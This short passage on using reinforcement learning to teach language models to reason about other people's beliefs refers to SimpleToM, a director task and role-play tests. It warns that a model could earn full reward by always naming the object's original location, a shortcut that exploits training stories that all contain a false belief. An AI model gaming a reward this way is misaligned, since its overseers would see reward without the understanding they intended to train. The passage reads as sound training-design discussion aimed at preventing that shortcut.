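Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, could teach a narrow rule just as easily. If every training story contained a false belief, the model could earn full reward by always naming the place where the character left the object. SimpleToM would be a poor training set because its characters are never aware of the key fact. A developer could avoid this problem by adding an equal number of stories where the character sees the move, and by rewarding the model for what it does as well as for what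 it says about beliefs. To test transfer, the developer could then give the trained model the director task and a role-play scene, with no further training and no mention of anyone's perspective, and compare its results with those of the same model before training.
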